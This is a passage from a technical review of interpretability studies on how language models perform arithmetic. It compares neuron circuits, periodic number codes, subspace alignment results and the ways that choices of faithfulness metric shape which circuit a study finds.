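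They then ranked the neurons at the last token separately for each format, using only correctly answered prompts, and looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three. In Llama-3-8B, they found 784 such neurons for addition, about 49 per layer. If they took these from the top 200 in each layer, as their method suggests, about a quarter of each format's important neurons are also important for the other two. Random selection would give fewer than one shared neuron in the whole network on average. The shared proportion was largest when they kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons are also the least tied to one format.

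Ablating these shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness in all three formats, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping them and mean-ablating the other late neurons preserved most performance on addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed larger circuits. All attention heads and all layers before layer 16 stayed intact, so the test covers only the later MLPs. This would explain why Mamidanna and colleagues' circuit failed, since they restricted how information reaches the last token, and the formats probably differ most in that step.

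Naganna and colleagues chose calculations that a model got right in one format, such as code, but wrong in another, such as symbols. They then copied the shared neurons' activations from the correct run into the incorrect one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction and 80–85% for multiplication. Results for division were less consistent. Copying random neurons corrected almost none of the wrong answers.

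The repair shows that both formats can produce an answer from the same neurons. It doesn't establish the broader conclusion Naganna and colleagues draw, that the failures come from different activation states of one circuit rather than from separate circuits. In the correct run, the late neurons already carry information about the right answer, so copying their activations may simply transfer that answer. The incorrect run could have failed earlier, for example because its heads delivered the wrong operands.

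They also checked whether a shared neuron follows the same type of heuristic in every format, using Nikankin and colleagues' classification. For Llama-3-8B, the results were:

| Operation | Shared neurons | Neurons with a label | Same types in all three formats | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 20.1% | 2.4% |
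| Division | 768 | 424 | 24.8% | 2.1% |

The agreement is far above chance and is most convincing for addition. For every other operation, only about a quarter of the neurons or fewer match exactly. Exact matching is strict, because a neuron can have several types at once. On a more lenient measure, the average overlap between a neuron's types in two formats was 0.76 for multiplication, but shuffling the types among neurons still gave 0.57, so many multiplication neurons must have similar types to one another.

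### Number words in three languages

A model might use the same neurons for every format when it succeeds but not when it fails. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, September 2026) tested this in 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models attempted 2,000 addition and subtraction problems with two or three numbers, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

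For each format, the researchers used attribution patching to find the top 1% of MLP neurons at the last token. The corrupted prompt swaps every plus and minus, so "44 + 22 =" becomes "44 − 22 =". Since the models often fail when problems are written in words, the researchers measured the model's preference for its own answer to the original prompt over its own answer to the corrupted one, whether or not either was correct.

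| Format | Median accuracy | Average IoU with the digit circuit | Correlation between IoU and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An IoU of 0.145 means the English and digit circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets would have an IoU of about 0.005, so even the Italian circuit overlaps with the digit circuit far more than it would by chance.

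The digit circuit also helps predict which individual problems a model gets right. de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the digit circuit's neurons on each problem. The answer was almost always wrong when the total was low and more often right, though not reliably, when it was high. The median correlation between the total and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. When the researchers used actual patching instead of attribution scores, which approximate it, the correlation was positive in 35 of the 38 combinations of model and format, and it was much weaker for random neurons.

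In Llama-3.1-8B, this score did at least as well as two simpler predictors, both probes trained to predict correctness on digit problems. In English, it explained about as much of the variation in correctness as another simpler predictor, the model's uncertainty about its next token (11.0% and 11.9%). Uncertainty explained more than the score in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%).

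Low overlap may be a result of failure rather than its cause. The typical model gets 93% of the Italian problems wrong, so its Italian circuit mostly describes how it produces wrong answers. An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B supports this reading, using problems selected so that 80% of the answers in each format were correct. A digit circuit found on correctly answered problems predicted success on problems written in words, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38, while one found on incorrectly answered problems barely did, with correlations of −0.05 to 0.11. On these balanced samples, the circuit from each format also predicted success in every other format.

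The circuit for correct calculation, not something specific to digits, therefore seems to predict success. This agrees with Naganna and colleagues, who found substantial sharing among correct answers. Measuring the overlap between formats on the balanced samples would show how much of the difference between English and Italian remains when accuracy is equal. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies which neurons a problem engages but not what those neurons compute.

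### Text and images

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) compared directions rather than neurons. It used subspace alignment to test whether Gemma4-12B-it stores results along the same directions whether it adds or subtracts, and whether it reads the problem as text or from an image. For each of the four combinations, the study found 22 directions at layer 43 of 48 that control the answer. Swapping the values along these directions between two prompts made the model write the other prompt's full answer in 69–86% of cases.

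They then used the directions from one combination on another. The table gives the effect as a share of what the second combination's own directions achieve, after subtracting the effect of random directions.

| What differs | Same directions | After a fitted rotation and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 77.3% | 82.8% |
| Text or image | 53.2% | 91.4% |
| Both | about 38% | 80.7% |

The results of addition and subtraction are thus stored in largely the same way within text or within images. Between text and images, the directions differ, but the numbers keep nearly the same arrangement, much as Yan found for the digits of an answer in different contexts. The rotations that Juan and colleagues fitted worked on numbers left out of the fitting, but random rotations did not work.

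This similarity might exist only because the model is about to write the same digit in each case. Gemma 4 writes 52 as "5" and then "2". Juan and colleagues therefore split the 22 directions into nine that align with the output directions of the digits and 13 that have no direct effect on the next digit. The arrangement of the numbers was still present in those 13 directions. After alignment, the values along them identified a new number among 20 candidates 75.5% of the time.

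The 13 directions also affect what the model writes later. Juan and colleagues took the nine output directions from a prompt with the answer 52 and the other 13 from a prompt with the answer 57. The model still wrote "5" first, but then usually wrote "7". Across such pairs, the full answer matched the number from the 13 directions in 69.2% of cases, compared with 8.9% when those directions came from an unrelated number. Gemma 4 therefore already holds information about the units digit when it writes the tens digit of a two-digit answer.

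The common arrangement is better evidence of how the model stores a result than of how it calculates one. Layer 43 is near the end of the network, and Juan and colleagues found the same arrangement when the model only had to repeat a number, so the arrangement is not specific to addition or subtraction.

The results replicate in Ministral-3-14B, but one comparison is evidence against applying the periodic account to every model. The 11 directions closest to Fourier features recovered 84% of the full intervention's effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma 4.

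### Longer numbers

An earlier study suggested that a model's circuit can change within a single operation. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) gave Gemma-2-2b sums of two numbers, each one to eight digits long, for a total of 64 combinations of lengths. They patched the attention heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts for each combination and compared which heads mattered across combinations.

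The combinations fell into three groups: numbers of equal length, sums with one single-digit number, and everything else. For numbers of equal length, the important heads were mostly in layers 14 to 17. For sums with a single-digit number, head importance peaked in both early and late layers, and which heads mattered also depended on which number was longer. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model switches between algorithms as the task changes, and that this may be why it generalises poorly.

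Sun and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish a change in the algorithm from a change in how the heads find the digits. Gemma gives each digit its own token, so when the numbers change length, the heads have to find matching digits at different distances. The experiment also left the MLPs unpatched, on the assumption that the heads manipulate the numbers while the MLPs mainly retrieve facts, but the patching studies of other models suggest that the MLPs combine the operands. Accuracy also falls as the numbers get longer, and the prompts don't appear to be limited to those the model answers correctly. Some of the differences may therefore arise because the model is getting the problem wrong, not because it is solving it differently, as with the Italian number words.

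### How general the mechanism is

Anyone who claims that a model has one general arithmetic mechanism should specify which part of the calculation it covers. The routes that bring the operands to the last token vary with the prompt. Llama-3-8B's circuit for bare sums fails on code, and multiplication needs extra heads. The evidence for a shared mechanism comes mainly from later in the network, where the same neurons support correct answers in symbols, words and code.

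Even there, the step that combines the operands could differ between formats. Probes can decode the answer in Llama-3-8B by layer 19, and most of the layers that Naganna and colleagues examined come after that point. A model could combine 36 and 59 in one way for symbols and in another for code, then use the same neurons to write both results.

One could test this in Llama-3.1-8B with Feucht and colleagues' operand swaps. The test would copy the values along the directions that carry the first operand, just before the layer-18 MLP, from "36+59=" into a Python prompt that adds 20 and 59. If the model then answered 95 instead of 79, the components after that point could combine operands from either format. The same test with a subtraction prompt would show whether addition and subtraction share a code for their operands as well as for their results.

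## Where the accounts conflict, and how much is due to method

The published accounts of addition sound incompatible, but no two of the main studies use the same combination of models, prompts, methods and units of analysis. Their different claims therefore don't necessarily mean that models add in different ways.

| Study | Models | Prompts and numbers | Method | Unit of analysis | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
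| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-J and three others | Worded questions, four operators, 1–300 | Activation patching | Attention layers, MLPs | Attention brings the operands to the last token, and late MLPs produce the result |
| Yu and Ananiadou | Llama-7B, GPT-J | Mostly two-digit numbers | Removing heads, comparing neurons | Heads, neurons | A few heads store one-digit sums |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Bare "a+b=", four operators, 0–300 | Patching, labelling and silencing neurons | Neurons | An unordered collection of simple rules |
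| Zhou and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-2-XL | Worded sums, up to 260 | Filtering out waves | Layer outputs | Long periods give the size, short periods the remainder |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1-8B | Instruction plus "a+b=", 0–99 | Patching in fitted functions | Residual stream, heads, neurons | The model rotates helical number codes |
| Mamidanna and colleagues | Mainly Llama-3-8B | Mainly sums of three numbers, 0–100 | Blocking communication between tokens | Layers, heads | The last token calculates after a brief transfer |
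| Baeumel and colleagues, *Modular Arithmetic* | Mainly Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B | Three-digit sums, mostly without carries | Swapping groups of neurons | Groups of neurons | Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds |
| Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "calc: 36+59=", maps for 0–99 | Attribution graphs | Transcoder features | Parallel paths for rough size and last digit |
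| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | "a+b=", 1–100; months, weekdays, hours | Subspace alignment | Subspaces, neurons | 28 neurons write the sum on circles with base-10 periods |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Mainly sums of three ten-digit numbers | Error patterns, probes | Estimated carry | The model rounds a continuous estimate of the carry |

### Rules or an algorithm

Suppose that a neuron in GPT-J receives the input

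$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-5)}{10}$$

Suppose a neuron's input is a cosine wave that repeats every 10 and peaks at sums ending in 5. On "36+59=" the input is 1. It is 0.81 when the sum is 94 or 96, 0.31 when it is 93 or 97, and −1 when it is 90 or 100. If the neuron passes on only the part above 0.8, its output is 0.2 for sums that end in 5, about 0.01 for sums that end in 4 or 6, and zero for all others. There are two correct ways to describe this neuron. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who fit waves to the inputs of neurons, would call it a neuron with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues, who map the outputs, would call it a rule, "the sum ends in 5".

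The classification by Nikankin and colleagues partly hides this overlap. Their remainder rules leave out division by 10 and by 100 because they count these as digit patterns, so "remainder 5 after division by 10" appears as "5 in the units place", and "remainder 95 after division by 100" as "ends in 95". Their scoring also can't distinguish a smooth wave that peaks at sums ending in 5 from a switch that turns on only for those sums, because both would get a perfect score when judged by activations alone.

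A wave formula can also partly fit a switch. If $\theta = 2\pi(n-5)/10$, a switch that is 1 for numbers ending in 5 and 0 for all others equals

$$\frac{1}{10}\big(1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta + 2\cos 3\theta + 2\cos 4\theta + \cos 5\theta\big)$$

The waves in this formula have periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula includes only 10, 5 and 2, which account for 56% of the switch's variation. Adding periods 3.33 and 2.5 to their formula would be a simple test of whether the neuron's input is already a sharp rule or is a smooth wave. A much better fit would mean it is a sharp rule, and almost no change would mean it is a smooth wave.

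The two groups also searched different layers of GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues started their search for heuristics at layer 17, the earliest layer from which their probe could recover the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the code for the sum and that later MLPs turn it into an answer. The search for heuristics therefore missed layers 14 to 16, which help combine the operands. It mostly covered layers where Kantamneni and Tegmark also found neurons that respond to the sum and promote matching answers. In Llama 3-8B, the search started at layer 16, the layer where the last operand arrives, so it probably missed much less.

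Nikankin and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, do not rule out the other account. They call Fourier features a partial view of a mechanism that also includes heuristics relying on those features.

The accounts still differ on whether the neurons work together. If the model adds angles, neurons with the same period should write to the same plane, and rotating by 36 degrees in the period-10 plane should raise the last digit by one for every sum. There is no reason to expect either result if the neurons follow independent rules. Feucht and colleagues found shared planes in Llama-3.1-8B, which is good evidence that at least 28 neurons are coordinated.

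The irregular neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found fit a bag of heuristics better than a wave. But the examples come from subtraction and division, so they are better evidence against a single algorithm for all four operators than against the Clock algorithm for addition.

### Digits or periods

For a sum $n$, the units digit $s_0$ and the tens digit $s_1$ are

$$s_0 = n \bmod 10, \qquad s_1 = \left\lfloor \frac{n \bmod 100}{10} \right\rfloor$$

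The units digit repeats every 10 numbers and the tens digit every 100. For example, the sums 95 and 195 have the same tens digit because both leave a remainder of 95 when divided by 100. A "units circuit" could therefore be the same neurons as a group with period 10, and a "tens circuit" could be the same neurons as a group with period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark make this connection when they describe decimal digits as a helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

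The periods that Feucht and colleagues found also fit a digit code. Periods 20, 50 and 100 can encode the tens digit just as periods 2, 5 and 10 can encode the units digit, so the list of periods alone is not enough to choose between the two accounts.

The shape of the waves could distinguish a digit code from a smooth periodic one. In a digit code, a neuron for odd tens digits has one value from 80 to 89 and another from 90 to 99, whereas a smooth wave with period 20 changes a little with every number. The stepped version also contains a wave with period 6.67, about a third as strong as the main one, which the smooth version lacks. One could look for this extra wave in the period-20 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B.

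The accounts also differ on carrying. In 36 + 59, if the tens neurons read only the digits 3 and 5, they need a carry from elsewhere to get 9. If they read the whole operands on a circle with period 100, no separate carry is necessary, because the angles of 36 and 59 add up to the angle of 95. The second account would explain why the tens digit mostly stayed the same when Baeumel and colleagues inserted the units neurons' activations from a sum with a carry, since the period-100 neurons would still have read the original operands.

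"36+62=", whose answer is 98, is a better prompt than "36+59=" for telling the two codes apart. If an experimenter lowered the model's rough estimate to 92 without changing the code for the last digit, a model that picks the number ending in 8 closest to its estimate would answer 88. A model with a digit code would still answer 98, because 92 and 98 have the same tens digit. On "36+59=", both models would give the same answer for any estimate between 90 and 100, because the closest number ending in 5 is always 95.

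### Two paths or one

The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku correspond closely to long and short periods. The rough-size path has the same function as the long waves that Zhou and colleagues filtered out of GPT-2-XL's MLPs, and the last-digit path has the same function as the short waves. This is compatible with describing the number code as a single helix, because a helix has several components that a model can process separately. In GPT-J, the directions for these components are mostly perpendicular. The main exception is an overlap between the linear part and one of the two period-100 directions, both of which carry information about rough size.

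The number of paths depends on how finely one groups the components. Feucht and colleagues sort their neurons into six periods, and the fuller graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has a third path, with a precision between those of the other two. These results are not evidence that Haiku uses two paths where Llama uses one.

The accounts differ more substantially on how the last digits combine. Haiku's graph has a lookup feature for the pair 6 and 9. A complete lookup table would have 55 entries, one for every unordered pair of digits, and a model could lose one entry without losing the others. Suppressing the entry for 6 and 9 should impair the model's answers to 36 + 59 and 16 + 79 but not to 37 + 58, although all three answers are 95. If the model adds angles instead, the same few neurons handle many pairs of digits, and damaging them should affect all three answers.

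The rough-size path might also differ from a long-period wave. A wave with period 100 that peaks at 92 also peaks at 192, where a feature for "the sum is near 92" should be inactive. The maps of Haiku's features cover sums up to 198, so they can be used to check this.

### Three counts of neurons

The studies report circuits of 28 neurons, 200 neurons per layer, and 1% of all neurons, but these figures measure different things. GPT-J and Llama 3-8B both have 458,752 MLP neurons, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

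| | Feucht and colleagues | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 3-8B | GPT-J |
| Neurons kept | 28 | 3,200 | 4,587 |
| Layers searched | 18 | 16–31 | all |
| Reason for keeping a neuron | It writes along the directions that carry the sum | Patching it changes the answer strongly | It has a large estimated effect on the answer |
| MLPs left whole | All other layers | Layers 0–15 | None at the last token |
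| Measure | Accuracy | Logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit | Accuracy |

The 28 neurons are the main ones that write the sum in one layer. To answer "36+59=", the model also needs the rest of the network to supply the operands and turn the sum into a token. The 3,200 neurons also include those that promote particular answers in later layers. The 4,587 neurons cover the whole depth of the network, so they must do everything the MLPs have to do at the last token.

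The choice of measure also affects the size of the circuit a study reports. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that ablating some neurons raised the average logit of the right answer but lowered accuracy. They suspect that the ablation helps a lot on some prompts and not at all on others, so they used accuracy to choose the size of their circuit. A logit-based measure could have led to a smaller circuit in the same model.

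Baeumel and colleagues' digit circuits are much larger, at about 60% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B, because they include any neuron whose activation depends enough on a pair of digits, whether or not it affects the answer. To compare the circuits directly, one would rank the neurons of layer 18 in a single model by each of these criteria. If the 28 neurons were among the 200 with the largest effects, the smaller circuit would be part of the larger one.

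### Which wrong answers to expect

The accounts all predict that an intact model answers 95, so the useful experiments change the model in ways for which the accounts predict different answers.

| Change on "36+59=" | Forecasts | Run so far |
|---|---|---|
| Silence the neurons that separate odd from even sums | Smooth periodic code: 94 or 96 gains most. Independent rules: a number that fits the remaining rules, such as 90 | On months questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where the neighbouring months gained |
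| Remove the linear part of the sum's code | Helix: the model confuses 95 with 195. Range rules or a "near 92" feature: 95 | Not directly, but sums copied from months questions into additions sometimes gave answers 100 too large |
| Give the tens neurons their activations from "36+52=" | Separate carry mechanism: 95. Tens neurons that include the carry, or a period-100 code: 85 | No. Baeumel and colleagues inserted units neurons from a sum with a carry, where a separate carry and a period-100 code give the same forecast |
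| Suppress the response to the digits 6 and 9 | Both a table and a periodic code: a wrong last digit. On "37+58=", a table still gives 95, but a periodic code is damaged | On "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not on "37+58=" |
| Turn all periodic components from 95 to 98 | Periodic code: 98. Rules that don't read these directions: 95 | On small sums in Llama-3.1-8B, with the circles enlarged tenfold |

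The result for odd and even sums is the most informative so far. If the model relied on a separate rule for remainders after division by 5, then without the two neurons it should have confused the sum 14 with 9 or 19. Instead, the probability moved to adjacent months, as expected if the model uses a smooth code. But questions about months require a conversion after the addition, and the experiment covers only one layer of one model.

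Nikankin and colleagues could add evidence with their existing method. They silenced neurons by label and reported how accuracy changed, but not which wrong answers the model gave. They could silence the neurons labelled "the sum ends in 5", for example. If these neurons carry smooth waves, accuracy should fall more on sums ending in 4 and 6 than on sums ending in 1. If the neurons are independent switches, accuracy should not fall much on either group.

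### How the choice of prompts changes the circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, questioned the assumption in most circuit studies that a model handles all prompts for a task in the same way. Researchers usually average each component's importance over all the prompts and report a single circuit, which hides any differences in how the model handles them.

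To show this, they mixed two tasks on purpose. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they combined sums such as "10 + 50 =" with questions about which object is in which box, and kept the most important 5% of the connections between heads and MLPs. The circuits had these faithfulness scores:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
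| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for sums does not work for boxes, and the circuit for boxes barely works for sums. Yet the mixed prompts produced a circuit of the same size that works for both. Its connections came almost entirely from the other two circuits: 28% were in both, 15% only in the circuit for sums, 55% only in the circuit for boxes, and 2% in neither. High faithfulness is therefore no evidence that a circuit contains a single mechanism. The same applies to the combined circuit for all four operators in Llama 3-8B.

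The method of ranking connections also mattered. The results above come from a method that combines gradients from several points between the original prompt and a corrupted one. When Rai and colleagues used a cruder gradient estimate on the same mixture, the circuit scored 0.71 on sums and only 0.08 on boxes.

They then looked for such differences within single tasks. They wrote several versions of each task, found a circuit for each version, and tested it on another version. Across four tasks and three models, each circuit worked on the other's version in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

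Only five of these pairs involve arithmetic, all in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The versions were sums of two numbers, sums of three numbers, and three wordings, such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:". Both circuits transferred in three pairs, but only one did in each of the other two. In one of those two, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two didn't work on sums of three. The choice of prompts can therefore change the circuit that researchers find for addition.

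The failed transfers in arithmetic are weaker evidence for different mechanisms because they occur in only one direction, and Rai and colleagues treat only failures in both directions as strong evidence. A small loss is also enough to count as a failure. They count a transfer as failed if the circuit falls short of the other version's own circuit by more than a margin for chance variation, which for arithmetic is only 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points. They calculated this margin by resampling the test prompts for a fixed circuit, so it ignores how much the circuit would change if they searched for it again with new prompts from the same version.

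The experiment also does not test the bag of heuristics, which Rai and colleagues cite as an example of several mechanisms in one task. Each MLP is one unit in their circuits, so the model could use entirely different neurons within the same MLPs for 36 + 59 and 36 + 52, and the circuits would still be identical. Their method for grouping prompts represents each prompt by the components that matter for it, then groups similar prompts. Using single neurons as the components could reveal such differences. If the groups matched last digits or carries, they would show where addition divides into separate parts.

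Their results also show that overlap scores barely distinguish circuits that can replace each other from circuits that can't. The median overlap between two circuits was 0.54 when both transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did.

### What a faithfulness score measures

A single circuit can also get different scores. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation test:

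- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to change a whole component, one connection or a complete path
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to destroy the original signal or restore it
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

One paper compared seven well-known studies of other tasks and found that each differed from all the others in at least one methodological choice. After testing several published circuits, it concluded that their scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because the choice of ablation determines what the circuit has to do.

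In the arithmetic studies, too, the circuit can depend on the method. Mamidanna and colleagues' circuit worked with one way of isolating the tokens and failed with four others. Nikankin and colleagues averaged activations over all four operators in equal proportion. This average doesn't specify the operator, so the addition circuit has to include a head that copies "+". An average over additions alone would already include the operator, and the circuit might then need fewer than six heads.

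Kantamneni and Tegmark's count of heads isn't comparable with Nikankin and colleagues' count, perhaps partly because the two tests work in opposite directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark restored 20 heads in a corrupted run of GPT-J, while Nikankin and colleagues ablated all but six heads in an ordinary run of Llama 3-8B. Miller and colleagues point out that restoring a circuit lets the original signal continue through connections outside it, while ablating everything else forces the signal through the circuit. The two counts therefore measure different things, in addition to coming from different models.

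Miller and colleagues ask researchers to state precisely what they claim about a circuit, but don't recommend one correct test. For example, researchers can check the claim that six heads are enough to provide the information about which numbers to add and that the model should add them, while "addition uses six heads" doesn't specify what the rest of the network supplies.

### More than one explanation for the same behaviour

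More than one explanation may pass even a precise test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) distinguishes two research strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, as Nikankin and colleagues did. In "what-then-where", they start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that match it, as Feucht and colleagues did with subspace alignment.

Neither strategy guaranteed a unique result in the experiments. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network, and a single algorithm could match different subspaces of it.

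At least two of these problems arise in the dispute over arithmetic. The neuron for sums ending in 5 has two valid interpretations. Geiger and colleagues also showed in experiments that a subspace that behaves like the result of a comparison may instead hold the two inputs separately.

Some accounts of addition may still be better than others. Two explanations that fit the same tests can imply different results for a new one, such as suppressing the lookup for 6 and 9 and checking the model's answer to "37+58=". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also refers to a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests. Arithmetic studies often combine methods, but usually to support their own account, and few of their experiments could have favoured a rival.

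### Subspaces that work for the wrong reason

Subspace alignment can also pick out directions that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping activations along some of these directions can still change the model's answer as predicted.

An invented example with two coordinates shows how. The coordinate $x$ holds the sum, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read $y$, but $y$ is zero on every ordinary prompt, and the model gets its answer in some other way. The vector is (80, 0) on "21+59=" and (95, 0) on "36+59=". Swapping along the diagonal direction $r = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

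$$(80,0) + r\,\big(r\cdot(95,0) - r\cdot(80,0)\big) = (87.5,\ 7.5)$$

The swap moves half of the difference in $x$ into $y$. If later layers add $2y$ to the answer, the model outputs 95, as if $r$ carried the sum. But $x$ has no effect on the answer, and $y$ never varies in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call the route through $y$ a "dormant parallel pathway". Subspace alignment could find such a direction, because training rewards any direction that produces the predicted answers.

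Makelov and colleagues conclude that subspace patching needs additional evidence, not that it is unsuitable for interpretability. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) appeared two months later.

Feucht and colleagues provide some of the additional evidence. When they silenced the 28 neurons that write along the directions they had trained, accuracy on addition fell sharply. The experiment involved no swap, and silencing neurons that feed only a dormant route would not have lowered accuracy, so these neurons must matter in normal use.

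The evidence that the model uses the directions themselves is less conclusive. A neuron needed a score of only 0.4 to qualify, so as little as 16% of the squared length of its output may lie within those directions. Switching the neuron off also removes the rest of its output, which could account for some of the lost accuracy. A stricter experiment would leave the neurons active and remove only the part of their output that lies within the trained directions. If accuracy fell almost as far, the model would have to be using those directions when it adds.
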